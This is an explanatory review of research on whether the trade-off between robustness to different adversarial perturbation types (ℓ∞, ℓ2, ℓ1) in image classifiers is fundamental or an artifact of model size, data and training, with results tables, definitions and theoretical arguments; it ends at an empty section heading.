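# Is the trade-off between robustness to different perturbation types fundamental, or a product of model size, data and training method?

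## What the trade-off is, how it is measured and what "fundamental" could mean

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Carefully chosen changes to a picture can make the classifier give the wrong answer, even when a person can hardly see them. Researchers call pictures altered this way adversarial examples. Since about 2017, researchers have been able to train networks that resist such changes fairly well, provided the changes are all of one kind. This resistance carries over poorly to other kinds, and a network trained against several kinds at once usually does worse on each than a network trained against that kind alone. This is the robustness trade-off between perturbation types. Some researchers attribute it to the images themselves, others to networks that are too small, data that are too scarce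 or training methods that are too crude. They disagree partly because they use the same name for different measurements.

### Three ways to change an image

Much of the work uses CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers scaled to between 0 and 1. An attacker adds a perturbation δ, a list of 3,072 changes. The threat model, or perturbation type, fixes which perturbations the attacker may use. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines it as the set of valid images z with d(x, z) ≤ ε, where x is the original image, d is a distance and ε is the budget. The choice of d determines the perturbation type.

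The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. Under the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, the attacker may change all 3,072 values, but none by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and its usual budget is 0.5. The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes, and its usual budget is 12. That is enough to change 12 values all the way from 0 to 1 and leave the other 3,060 untouched, so ℓ1 attacks tend to produce a few conspicuous specks, while ℓ∞ attacks produce faint noise across the whole image.

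None of these three sets contains another. An ℓ∞ perturbation that changes every value by the full allowance has an ℓ1 norm of 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96, which is eight times the ℓ1 budget. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 is well within the ℓ1 budget but is about thirty times the ℓ∞ limit. Croce and Hein (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models*, note that researchers choose the budgets so that no set contains another. If one set contained the others, a defence against it would cover all three and there would be no trade-off.

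### Adversarial training

The standard defence is to attack the network at every step of its training and then train it on the attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this procedure, adversarial training, the form that the field still uses:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights, S the set of allowed perturbations, and L the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. E is the average over images. In the inner maximum, an attacker finds the perturbation in S that gives the highest loss for each image. In the outer minimum, the trainer adjusts the weights to make the average of these worst-case losses as small as possible.

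Researchers can't solve the inner problem exactly for a real network, so they usually approximate the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD computes how the loss changes with each input value, takes a small step that raises the loss, moves back to the nearest point of S if the step has left it, and repeats, perhaps ten times during training and a hundred or more in testing. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (Maini, Wong and Kolter, 2020) describes how the step depends on the perturbation type. An ℓ∞ step moves every value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of the gradient. An ℓ2 step follows the gradient itself. A pure ℓ1 step changes only the value with the steepest gradient, which is so slow that in practice researchers spread the change over several values.

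The worst-case loss is defined over the set S, so a low value rules out successful attacks within S but not outside it. Croce and Hein (2022) show how much this matters. They trained the same small network, a ResNet-18, in several ways on CIFAR-10 with the budgets above. The figures are robust accuracies, the percentage of test images that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. "Clean" is accuracy with no attack.

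| Trained against | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | All three at once (union) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 84.0 | 48.1 | 59.7 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| ℓ2 only | 88.9 | 27.3 | 68.7 | 25.3 | 20.9 |
| ℓ1 only | 85.9 | 22.1 | 64.9 | 59.5 | 22.1 |
| All three, worst case per image | 80.4 | 45.7 | 66.0 | 48.6 | 44.0 |

The model trained only on ℓ∞ attacks has almost no robustness to ℓ1 attacks. Training on whichever of the three attacks raises the loss most fixes this, and the resulting multi-threat model does far better in the last column than any model trained on a single attack. But it does worse than each single-attack model against the attack that model was trained on, by between two and three points for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 and by almost eleven for ℓ1.

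### Average accuracy, union accuracy and the gap

There are two common ways to boil such a row down to one number. Write A(f; S) for the share of test images that a classifier f gets right under every perturbation in S. For perturbation types S₁ to Sₙ, Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define (in terms of error rates, which come to the same thing):

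average accuracy = [ A(f; S₁) + … + A(f; Sₙ) ] / n

union accuracy = A(f; S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ)

Union accuracy is the share of images that the classifier gets right under every perturbation type. It can therefore never exceed the lowest of the individual accuracies, as *S2O* (2026) points out. Tramèr and Boneh think average accuracy shows the trade-off most clearly, but they prefer union accuracy for security because a real attacker will pick whichever type works on a given image. The two measures can rank methods differently. In the 2022 comparison, a scheme that draws one perturbation type at random for each batch of training images reached an average of 54.2% and a union of 40.4%, while the worst-case scheme in the table reached 53.4% and 44.0%.

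Neither number measures the trade-off by itself. For that one needs to know what specialists could have done. The multi-threat gap compares the two:

gap = the lowest A(fᵢ; Sᵢ) among the single-threat models − union accuracy of the multi-threat model

where each fᵢ is a model trained against Sᵢ alone, comparable in size, data and training effort.

A test set of ten images shows why the lowest single-threat score is the right baseline. Suppose one single-threat model withstands its attack on 7 images and another withstands its own on 6. A single classifier that matched both scores would have a union score (the number of images on which it withstands both attacks) of at most 6, reached when the 6 images are all among the 7. If the two sets overlap as little as possible, the union score is 7 + 6 − 10 = 3, so pooling the two models' successes guarantees only 3. An actual ensemble of the two models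 may do even worse, because Tramèr and Boneh observe that such an ensemble may resist neither attack. A multi-threat model that withstands both attacks on 5 images has a gap of 6 − 5 = 1.

The evidence suggests that full overlap is close to a realistic ceiling. In the table above, the multi-threat model withstands ℓ∞ attacks on 45.7% of images and all three attacks on 44.0%, so on only 1.7% of images does it withstand ℓ∞, the hardest threat, but fail against another. Tramèr and Boneh saw much the same in 2019 and concluded that, for most images, their models were robust either to every perturbation type or to none.

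Their own experiments give two examples. On CIFAR-10, with ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations and somewhat smaller budgets than are now usual, the specialists reached 71.0% and 66.2%, so the ceiling was 66.2%. The best multi-threat model had a union accuracy of 61.1%, which is 5.1 points below the ceiling. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with ℓ∞ perturbations paired with small rotations and shifts, the ceiling was 91.4% and the union accuracy was 83.8%, a gap of 7.6 points.

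The measure uses only the weakest specialist as its reference, so it can miss losses on easier threats. The ResNet-18 in the table has a gap of 48.1 − 44.0 = 4.1 points, which does not reflect the eleven points it lost on ℓ1, because ℓ∞ was already the harder threat.

### A rising union and a widening gap

Papers on multi-threat training mostly compare methods by union accuracy. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), for instance, reports 18.23% on CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photographs in a hundred classes), against 15.21% for an older method. That is progress, but these two figures don't show whether the trade-off has eased, because single-threat models improve as well.

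Union accuracy can rise even as the gap between it and the lowest single-threat accuracy widens. In the 2022 paper by Croce and Hein, a ResNet-18 had a lowest single-threat accuracy of 48.1% and a union accuracy of 44.0%, a gap of 4.1 points. For a much larger network, a WideResNet-70-16, the figures were 65.6% and 51.2%, a gap of 14.4 points, although its union accuracy was the best then reported. This comparison does not show that size makes the conflict worse, because the networks also differed in data and training. The large network had extra training images, and its multi-threat version came from only three passes of further training on a finished ℓ∞ model, whereas the small one trained against all three threats from the start.

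Some people instead divide the union accuracy by the lowest single-threat accuracy. The gap in points gives the percentage of test images lost to the conflict, while this ratio gives the share of attainable robustness that remains. The small network kept 91% of the attainable accuracy and the large one 78%, so both measures were worse for the large network. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. In an invented example, the lowest single-threat accuracy rises from 40% to 70% while the union accuracy rises from 30% to 58%. The gap widens from 10 to 12 points, but the ratio improves from 0.75 to 0.83. A claim that the trade-off is shrinking or growing therefore needs to specify which measure it uses.

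Differences in perturbation budgets also make results hard to compare. *S2O* evaluates at two sets of radii, one with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 and one with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, so neither set of results is directly comparable with results at 8/255 (ℓ∞), 0.5 (ℓ2) and 12 (ℓ1).

### How a weak attack distorts the gap

Every measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, because an attack may fail on an image either because no harmful perturbation exists or because the search was poor. In the ten-image example, if a poor search missed one vulnerable image for the multi-threat model, that model's score would rise to 6 and the gap would disappear. If it instead missed one for the weaker single-threat model, that model's score would rise from 6 to 7 and the gap would double to 2, with no change in either network.

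The most common cause is gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) quotes a definition in which a network masks its gradients when it has no useful gradients for generating adversarial examples. The adversarial examples still exist, but PGD cannot find them. Tramèr and Boneh found this on MNIST, where most pixels in an image are black. Networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks learned a first layer that ignores any pixel below a threshold about equal to the ℓ∞ budget. This works against ℓ∞ noise, which cannot raise a black pixel above the threshold. An ℓ1 or ℓ2 attack can, but the gradient is exactly zero until the pixel crosses the threshold, so a gradient-based search cannot tell which way to change the pixel. Their models trained on all three ℓp types learned the same thresholding and appeared robust to all three, until attacks that use no gradients cut accuracy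 to about 50%.

AutoAttack is designed to catch such cases without relying on the skill or goodwill of whoever runs the test. Croce and Hein assembled it in 2020 from four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that starts with large steps, halves them when the loss stops rising and restarts from the best point found so far. One version maximises the usual cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that stays informative even when a network's outputs are so large that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Applied to more than 50 networks from 35 papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but two cases,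 and for 13 networks the drop exceeded 10%. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for new defences and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

The ℓ1 version came a year later. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) showed that earlier ℓ1 attacks mishandled the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1 and so left part of the allowed set unexplored. Under the corrected attack, the ℓ1 accuracy of the best multi-threat network from Maini and colleagues fell from a reported 53.0% to 46.5%, so its union accuracy must therefore be below the 47.0% reported in the original paper. The ℓ1 accuracy of another defence, retrained from its authors' code, fell from 81.18% to 15.1%.

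Poorly trained specialists can distort the measured gap as much as poor testing. The ℓ1-only model that Maini and colleagues trained for comparison reached just 7.9% against ℓ1 attacks. The formula then gives a gap of 7.9 − 47.0, or about −39 points, as if training against three threats greatly helped against one. The specialist's training had failed in a way other groups had also seen. When Croce and Hein used their stronger attack during training, an ℓ1 specialist of the same general design reached 60.3%.

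### Four places a gap could come from

Suppose the attacks are strong, the specialists well trained, and a gap remains. There are at least four possible reasons:

1. No classifier of any kind can avoid it, because of how images and labels are distributed.
2. Some classifier avoids it, but none in the chosen family does, say among all networks with the ResNet-18 design. The shortage is one of capacity.
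3. The family contains such a classifier, but the available images do not single it out from others that fit them equally well. The shortage is one of data.
4. The images suffice, but the training recipe does not find it.

The list adapts one that Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) made in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* to explain why classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial examples at all. Their list has no separate entry for capacity. In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) made the case for capacity as an explanation of a related trade-off, between robustness and ordinary accuracy. There are artificial tasks on which every simple classifier fails under ℓ∞ attack but a more complex one, in some examples exponentially more complex, succeeds. Anyone restricted to simple classifiers faces a real trade-off on such a task, but the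 task itself does not require one.

Only the first reason makes the trade-off fundamental in the strict sense. A larger network, more images or better training could in principle remove a gap that comes from the other three, but a gap that comes from the data distribution can be removed only by changing the problem, for example by using smaller perturbation budgets. A gap could also fall between these two cases. Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task for which a robust classifier exists and a modest number of examples is enough to identify it, yet any algorithm in a broad class that covers most known learning methods would need an exponential number of steps to find it. A multi-threat gap of this kind would come from the training method rather than the data, but no practical training method could remove it.

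The measured gap mixes these sources together. Let M be the lowest single-threat accuracy actually achieved and U the union accuracy actually achieved, and let P and Q be the best values of each that any classifier whatever could reach. Then

M − U = (P − Q) + (Q − U) − (P − M)

The first bracket is the fundamental part. The second is how far the multi-threat model falls short of its ceiling, and the third is the same shortfall for the single-threat model. Nobody knows P or Q for photographs. The measured gap can therefore be large without any fundamental conflict, if multi-threat training lags behind, or small despite a real conflict, if the single-threat models are poor. It can also widen just because single-threat training improved first.

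Writers often don't say which of these they mean. In its review of earlier work, *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization (2025)* cites a source for "inherent trade-offs" between types of robustness but doesn't say whether they are inherent in the data, the networks or the training. Tramèr and Boneh were more careful. They proved that a trade-off is inherent in the data for a simple artificial distribution, but warned that such distributions are much simpler than real data and may not show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. For CIFAR-10 and MNIST, they said only that the trade-off they measured may have the same cause.

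## The case that the conflict is fundamental

The main argument that the data themselves force a trade-off comes from Tramèr and Boneh. They proved that no classifier can resist both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks on a small artificial classification task. They then measured a trade-off on photographs and suggested that it might have the same cause. The proof is short and hard to fault, so the dispute is about whether photographs resemble the artificial task closely enough for the proof to apply.

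### A task with two kinds of evidence

Each input in the task has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and d + 1 numbers, called features, from which a classifier must guess the label:

x₀ = y with probability p₀, and −y otherwise

x₁, …, x_d are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d

A classifier that uses only the strong feature x₀ is right with probability p₀. Each of the other features is weak, because its mean is much less than one standard deviation from zero. But there are many of them, and their sum predicts the label reliably. The mean of the sum is α standard deviations from zero, so a larger α makes the prediction more reliable. Tsipras and colleagues had introduced this distribution in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) to study the conflict between robustness and ordinary accuracy.

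The following numbers are illustrative and are not from Tramèr and Boneh. Let d be 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, and let α = 3 and p₀ = 0.95. Then η is about 0.054. Suppose the ℓ∞ attacker has a budget of 2η, or about 0.108, and so can shift every feature by roughly a tenth of a weak feature's natural spread. Suppose the ℓ1 attacker has a budget of 2, which is just enough to move x₀ from 1 to −1. Neither attacker can make the other's change, because shifting all the weak features by 0.108 has an ℓ1 norm of about 333, far over the ℓ1 budget, and flipping x₀ takes a change about 18 times the ℓ∞ limit.

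Three simple classifiers then have these accuracies, in per cent:

| Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x₀ | 95 | 95 | 0 |
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 99.9 | 0.1 | 99.8 |
| Weighted sum of all features, most accurate without attack | 99.9 | 0.5 | 99.1 |

The size of the sum explains the second row. The sum averages about 166 in the direction of the label, with a standard deviation of 55. The ℓ1 attacker can move it by only 2, but the ℓ∞ attacker can move it by 333, which puts its average 166 on the wrong side of zero. The third classifier uses both kinds of evidence, but it relies so much on the weak features that the ℓ∞ attack defeats it too. In every row, the two robust accuracies add up to no more than 100%.

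### Why no classifier can do better

Tramèr and Boneh prove in Theorem 1 that any classifier's error rates under the ℓ∞ attack with budget 2η and the ℓ1 attack with budget 2 average at least 1/2. They call such a pair of perturbation types mutually exclusive.

The conflict arises because the two attacks can make inputs with opposite labels look the same. For an input labelled +1, the ℓ∞ attacker subtracts 2η from every weak feature, which moves their mean from η to −η. The result has the strong feature of a +1 input and the weak features of a −1 input. For an input labelled −1, the ℓ1 attacker produces the same combination by flipping the sign of the strong feature, x₀.

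These two groups of attacked inputs follow the same distribution, so a classifier cannot distinguish them. If it outputs +1 on 80% of these inputs, it is right on 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. The same reasoning applies with the labels exchanged, so the classifier's accuracies under these two attacks add up to 100%. The attackers may have better perturbations available, so its two robust accuracies can add up to at most 100%.

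The argument applies to any classifier, whether it is a network of any size trained on any number of examples or a program given the exact distribution. A shortage of capacity, data or training skill therefore cannot explain the conflict on this task. The bound also applies to union accuracy, which can never exceed average accuracy. The best possible union accuracy is 50%, which a classifier can reach by always answering +1.

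With the numbers above, the fundamental part of the gap is large. The best possible accuracy against the ℓ∞ attack alone is 95%, because the attacker can erase the weak features and leave only x₀. Against the ℓ1 attack alone, it is at least 99.8%. Against both, it is 50%, which is 45 points below the lower of the two single-attack limits, and no improvement in training would reduce that difference.

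The perturbations can also be small. The ℓ∞ budget in the theorem is 2α/√d, so it halves when the number of features quadruples. A similar argument covers other pairs of norms, ℓp and ℓq, with p below 2 and 1/p + 1/q = 1. Flipping x₀ takes a perturbation of size 2 in every norm. Reversing all the weak features takes a perturbation of size 2α · d^(1/p − 1/2) in the ℓp norm, which grows with d because p is below 2. In the ℓq norm, the size is 2α · d^(1/q − 1/2), which shrinks as d grows because q is above 2. With enough features, x₀ is therefore easier to flip in the ℓp norm, while the weak features are easier to reverse in the ℓq norm. Tramèr and Boneh also proved a slightly weaker bound for ℓ∞ noise paired with small rotations and shifts.

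The theorem depends on the budgets. At 2η and 2, each attacker can exactly reverse one kind of evidence. Smaller budgets may leave some evidence that a classifier can use. For an ℓ∞ budget of 1.5η, Tramèr and Boneh themselves constructed a non-linear classifier with more than 50% accuracy against both attacks.

### Linear classifiers and concentric spheres

An earlier result on linear classifiers also suggests that the conflict is fundamental. These classifiers multiply each feature by a weight, add up the products and classify the input by the sign of the total. An ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε can shift this total by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. An ℓ1 attacker can shift it by up to ε times the largest absolute weight, by putting the whole budget on that one feature. Defending against ℓ∞ attacks therefore favors relying on a few strong features, while defending against ℓ1 attacks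 favors spreading the weight over many. Mathematicians call the two norms dual because the size of the weights in one norm determines how far an attack bounded in the other can shift the total.

Demontis, Russu and colleagues, in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017), found that the best penalty to add when training a linear classifier against ℓ1 attacks is the ℓ∞ norm of the weights, while the best against ℓ∞ attacks is the ℓ1 norm. They studied applications such as spam and malware detection, and built on work from 2009 by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, who had shown that training a linear support vector machine against worst-case perturbations is equivalent to training it normally with a suitable penalty. The 2017 result needs no assumption about the data, but it covers only linear classifiers. It shows that the two aims pull the weights in different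 directions, but it doesn't rule out a set of weights that satisfies both, which could exist for an easy enough task.

The other result is geometric and comes from *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018), which considers two classes of points on two spheres with the same centre. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues had introduced this kind of dataset in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) to study why adversarial examples exist. If every point on the boundary between the classes is to be as far as possible from both spheres in ℓ2 distance, the boundary is a third sphere halfway between them. For ℓ∞ distance, it is a different surface, which in places comes very close to the inner sphere.

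Suppose the radii are 1 and 2 and the space has d = 3,073 dimensions. The halfway sphere is 0.5 from each class in ℓ2 distance. By Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's formula, the surface that is best for ℓ∞ passes only about 0.03 above the poles of the inner sphere, so a small ℓ2 perturbation there crosses it. This distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. They also trained networks on the spheres with a method designed for ℓ∞ robustness. As they had predicted, the networks were less robust to ℓ2 attacks in higher dimensions.

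Khoury and Hadfield-Menell concluded that in general "no single decision boundary can be optimally robust in all norms". They used this to reject Schott and colleagues' claim that the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues "overfits" to ℓ∞, which was based on its accuracy falling to 35% under ℓ2 attacks. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell replied that the network had learned exactly what it was trained to learn, and that Schott and colleagues' own models had the same problem. One of these scored 80% against ℓ2 attacks and 8% against ℓ∞ attacks, and another scored 77% against ℓ∞ and 39% against ℓ2.

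The reply to the charge of overfitting is fair, but the spheres are weaker evidence than Theorem 1, because a boundary that is worse than the best ℓ∞ surface can still withstand an ℓ∞ attacker with a fixed budget. In the example with radii 1 and 2, the halfway sphere withstands every ℓ2 perturbation shorter than 0.5 and every ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 0.5/√3073, or about 0.009. No boundary can guarantee more in either norm, because the spheres are only twice those distances apart at their closest points. So whenever perfect robustness is possible against each attacker separately, the halfway sphere is perfectly robust to both. The two norms conflict only if the goal is to give each point the largest margin it could have.

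### From the artificial task to photographs

Theorem 1 can explain what happens with photographs only if they contain something like its two kinds of evidence, which is at least plausible. A few conspicuous details, such as a headlight or an eye, might survive faint noise over the whole image but not a handful of heavily altered pixels. A texture that covers a whole animal might survive the altered pixels but not the noise. Tramèr and Boneh hypothesize that current networks are so vulnerable because they learn superficial statistics of the data, and that these statistics share some properties with the artificial task.

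A strict conflict also requires that each attacker can make its kind of evidence point to another class, and that no third kind of evidence survives both attacks. The artificial task is built to meet both conditions. Tramèr and Boneh had no way to check them for photographs, so they checked whether trained networks show the trade-off one would expect from the theory.

They trained wide residual networks with the same design that Mądry and colleagues had used on CIFAR-10, each for about 205 passes through the training images. The perturbation budget was 4/255 for ℓ∞ and 2000/255, or about 7.8, for ℓ1. They wrote a new attack for ℓ1. In testing, they added two other kinds of ℓ1 attack and counted an image as robust only if all three failed. The figures are percentages of 1,000 test images.

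| Trained against | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | Both (union) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞ only | 92.0 | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| ℓ1 only | 90.8 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
| Both, using both attacks on each image | 91.1 | 64.1 | 60.8 | 59.4 |
| Both, using the worse attack on each image | 91.2 | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

The best multi-threat network scores 5.3 points lower than the ℓ∞ specialist on ℓ∞ attacks and 3.7 points lower than the ℓ1 specialist on ℓ1 attacks. Tramèr and Boneh mark both gaps as significant at the 95% level. The network's union accuracy is 5.1 points below the ceiling set by the ℓ1 specialist. The ℓ1 scores predate the corrected ℓ1 attack of 2021, so they may be somewhat too high for both kinds of network.

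The CIFAR-10 results show a trade-off, as the theory predicts, but a much weaker one. In the artificial task, a classifier that resists one attack fails almost completely against the other, whereas on CIFAR-10 the ℓ1 specialist still withstands ℓ∞ attacks on 53.4% of images. No classifier in the artificial task can beat guessing against both attacks, but the multi-threat network reaches 61.1% on CIFAR-10, where guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. ℓ∞ and ℓ1 perturbations are therefore not mutually exclusive on CIFAR-10 at these budgets, if "mutually exclusive" means that no classifier can beat guessing against both.

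The paper's formal definition is looser. It requires every classifier to have an average error of at least 1/C, where C is the number of classes. With two classes, this is the error rate of guessing, but with ten it is only 10%, while guessing gives 90%. Under a literal reading, two perturbation types could count as mutually exclusive on CIFAR-10 even if a classifier withstood each of them on 90% of images. This does not affect Theorem 1, which concerns two classes, but it matters when later writers apply the term to photographs.

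The experiment leaves open a partial conflict. Perhaps photographs contain some evidence that survives both attacks and some that survives only one, so that a perfect multi-threat classifier would still score a few points below perfect specialists. The gap of 5.1 points is compatible with that, but also with no conflict in the data at all, because every network had the same design and training images, and Tramèr and Boneh tried only two ways of combining the attacks. Their only other clue was that the multi-threat networks fitted their training data perfectly, which made them suspect that the networks had memorised images for lack of features that resist both attacks.

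### How far the authors and reviewers were willing to go

Tramèr and Boneh warned that their distribution is much simpler than real data, and wrote only that the trade-off "may be prevalent" in more complex settings. Gilmer and colleagues were also cautious. They had found that on the spheres even a small rate of ordinary errors puts adversarial examples close to most points. They wrote that if similar impossibility results held for other datasets, this would not make defence impossible, but a successful defence would need a model that generalises better.

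NeurIPS published Tramèr and Boneh's paper in 2019 along with three anonymous reviews. One reviewer called the theory "solid" and a neat extension of the work of Tsipras and colleagues. A second, who had not checked every derivation, considered the paper technically sound but described the setting as a "toy Gaussian dataset". This reviewer also pointed out that Demontis and colleagues had already studied the trade-off for linear classifiers, and asked for a discussion of dual norms, which the published version contains.

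None of the three reviewers disputed the theorem, but the third raised the most serious doubt about the results. This reviewer thought the trade-off looked less significant on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, so some of the results might be peculiar to MNIST and the explanation in terms of features might not be sufficient. The gap was indeed smaller on CIFAR-10, where the best multi-threat network's average accuracy was 64.1%, 4.5 points below the specialists' average of 68.6%. On MNIST with three ℓp attacks, the shortfall was about 17 points, though gradient masking accounted for part of it.

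### How later papers use the claim

Later papers cite the argument to support claims of very different strength. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* comes closest to asserting impossibility. It describes mutually exclusive perturbations as "a fundamental limitation" and defines them as pairs for which improving robustness against one attack "inevitably" reduces robustness against the other "under fixed optimization conditions". It credits the idea to a 2019 paper by Kang and colleagues, although the term and its formal definition are in Tramèr and Boneh. Their definition applies to every possible classifier, whereas this one applies to a network whose training conditions stay fixed.

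The paper's evidence is also about training. It starts with a CIFAR-10 network already trained against ℓ∞ attacks, trains it for three more passes through the data against one attack at a time, and measures how its robustness to each attack changes. The changes added up to a net loss. But training against the attack the paper calls "pixel" reduced robustness to that same attack, which a conflict between two attacks cannot explain. The paper names excessive drift in the network's weights as the main mechanism, although it traces the drift back to differences between the attacks. After training on 21 attacks with a method meant to limit the drift, average accuracy rose from 31.1% to 52.9% over the three ℓp attacks and from 35.9% to 50.7% over the other 18. These gains are measured from a network trained against ℓ∞ alone, so they don't rule out a trade-off. But they make a loss after training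 on one attack at a time poor evidence of a limit that no classifier could escape.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), led by Tramèr, makes another strong claim, but about a different conflict. It cites the 2019 result only to note that more robustness to ℓp noise can mean less robustness to other small perturbations. Its own argument concerns changes that alter what an image shows while the classifier's answer stays the same. If someone edits a handwritten 3 until people read it as an 8, a network trained to give one answer for every image within the perturbation budget may still answer 3. The researchers found such images inside regions where the best classifiers were provably robust. They concluded that pursuing ℓp robustness to resist arbitrary adversarial examples "may be inherently futile". That is a reason to choose budgets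 carefully, but it does not show that ℓ∞ and ℓ1 robustness are incompatible at budgets too small to change what people see.

Two papers from 2026 do not claim that robustness to several perturbation types at once is impossible. *Auto-ART* (2026) took ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, and tested them against several norms instead of ℓ∞ alone. Robust accuracy fell by 12.3 points when averaged over the norms and by 23.5 points under the worst norm, and ℓ1 attacks were consistently the weak point of models trained against ℓ∞. These figures show how poorly ℓ∞ robustness carries over to other norms, but they are little evidence of what a network trained against all the norms would have to give up. *S2O* tries to improve union accuracy by adding a penalty based on weight statistics to an existing multi-threat method. It calls the trade-off between robustness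 and ordinary accuracy "fundamental", but presents a method intended to reduce that trade-off too.

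## The case that the conflict is an artifact

Those who hold the opposite view accept Theorem 1 but deny that photographs resemble the artificial task. A person can usually name the object in a small photograph whether the picture carries faint noise or a dozen ruined pixel values. If human vision counts as a classifier that resists both, such a classifier exists, and networks must fall short because of how people build and train them. Nakkiran argues similarly about ℓ∞ attacks, rejecting the idea that robust classifiers don't exist because humans appear to classify images robustly. But human robustness is assumed here rather than measured, and an attacker who could search for the worst perturbation against one particular person might succeed more often than everyday experience suggests. The distances between images provide other evidence that doesn't depend on human vision.

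### How far apart the classes lie

If an attacker can turn two images with different labels into the same picture, no classifier can withstand the attack on both. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the ℓ∞ distance between images with different labels. They were studying the conflict between robustness and ordinary accuracy, and did not measure other distances. On CIFAR-10, the two closest training images with different labels are 0.212 apart, and no test image is closer than 0.220 to a training image of another class. Perturbing both images by the usual 8/255 brings them at most 0.063 closer, so they cannot become the same picture. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the smallest distance was 0.094, after they left out three faulty examples among 73,257.

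Yang and colleagues then proved that a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust if the classes are far enough apart. Suppose any two points with different labels are at least 2r apart, and an attacker can move an image by less than r. The classifier assigns each input the label of the nearest point. An attacked image is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so it is labeled correctly. The proof holds for any distance measure. They concluded that the conflict between robustness and accuracy is "not intrinsic" to image classification.

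They also objected to the artificial distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, which Tramèr and Boneh reused for Theorem 1. Its strong feature sometimes has the wrong sign and its weak features are unbounded, so inputs with opposite labels can be arbitrarily close together. In their measurements, real images with different labels were always some distance apart.

### Two perturbation types at once

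The ℓ∞ distance between two images is a poor guide to their distance in other norms. Two images that differed by 0.212 in a single value would pass the check above, yet an ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 12 could easily turn one into the other. With several perturbation types, an ℓ1 perturbation of one image could also produce the same picture as an ℓ∞ perturbation of another. The attackers in Theorem 1 succeed in this way. Yang and colleagues do not consider this case, but a test for it follows from the definitions.

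Let x and z be images with different labels. The ℓ∞ attacker starts from z and can move every value towards x by up to ε∞. Where the images differ by less than that, nothing remains to be done. Elsewhere a difference of |xᵢ − zᵢ| − ε∞ is left over, and the ℓ1 attacker, who starts from x, must pay for all of it. The two can therefore reach the same picture exactly when

Σ max(|xᵢ − zᵢ| − ε∞, 0) ≤ ε₁

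For two attackers who use the same norm, the condition is that the distance between the images is at most twice the budget.

Suppose two images, x and z, of 3,072 values differ by 0.3 in 40 values and by 0.02 in all the others. They are 0.3 apart in ℓ∞, about 2.2 in ℓ2 and about 73 in ℓ1, and each distance is more than twice the usual budget (0.031, 0.5 and 12). But the sum in the test is 40 × (0.3 − 0.031), or about 10.7, which is below the ℓ1 budget of 12, so no classifier can withstand both the ℓ1 attack on x and the ℓ∞ attack on z. Images can therefore be well separated in every norm and still not allow a classifier to be robust to all the attacks at once.

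However, such a pair would have to look odd. The two images could differ by no more than about 9 of the 255 brightness steps on average, and at most 174 of their values could differ by 0.1 or more. Images of an aeroplane and a bird might meet the condition if each object were a tiny speck against the same grey sky. Two images that differed by 0.2 everywhere would give a sum of about 518, more than forty times the budget.

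Checking CIFAR-10 directly would require computing this sum for the 1.125 billion pairs of training images with different labels, and for the 450 million pairs of a test image and a training image from different classes, and reporting the smallest values. The pairing of ℓ2 with ℓ∞ and that of ℓ2 with ℓ1 need similar tests.

### The lowest possible error on real images

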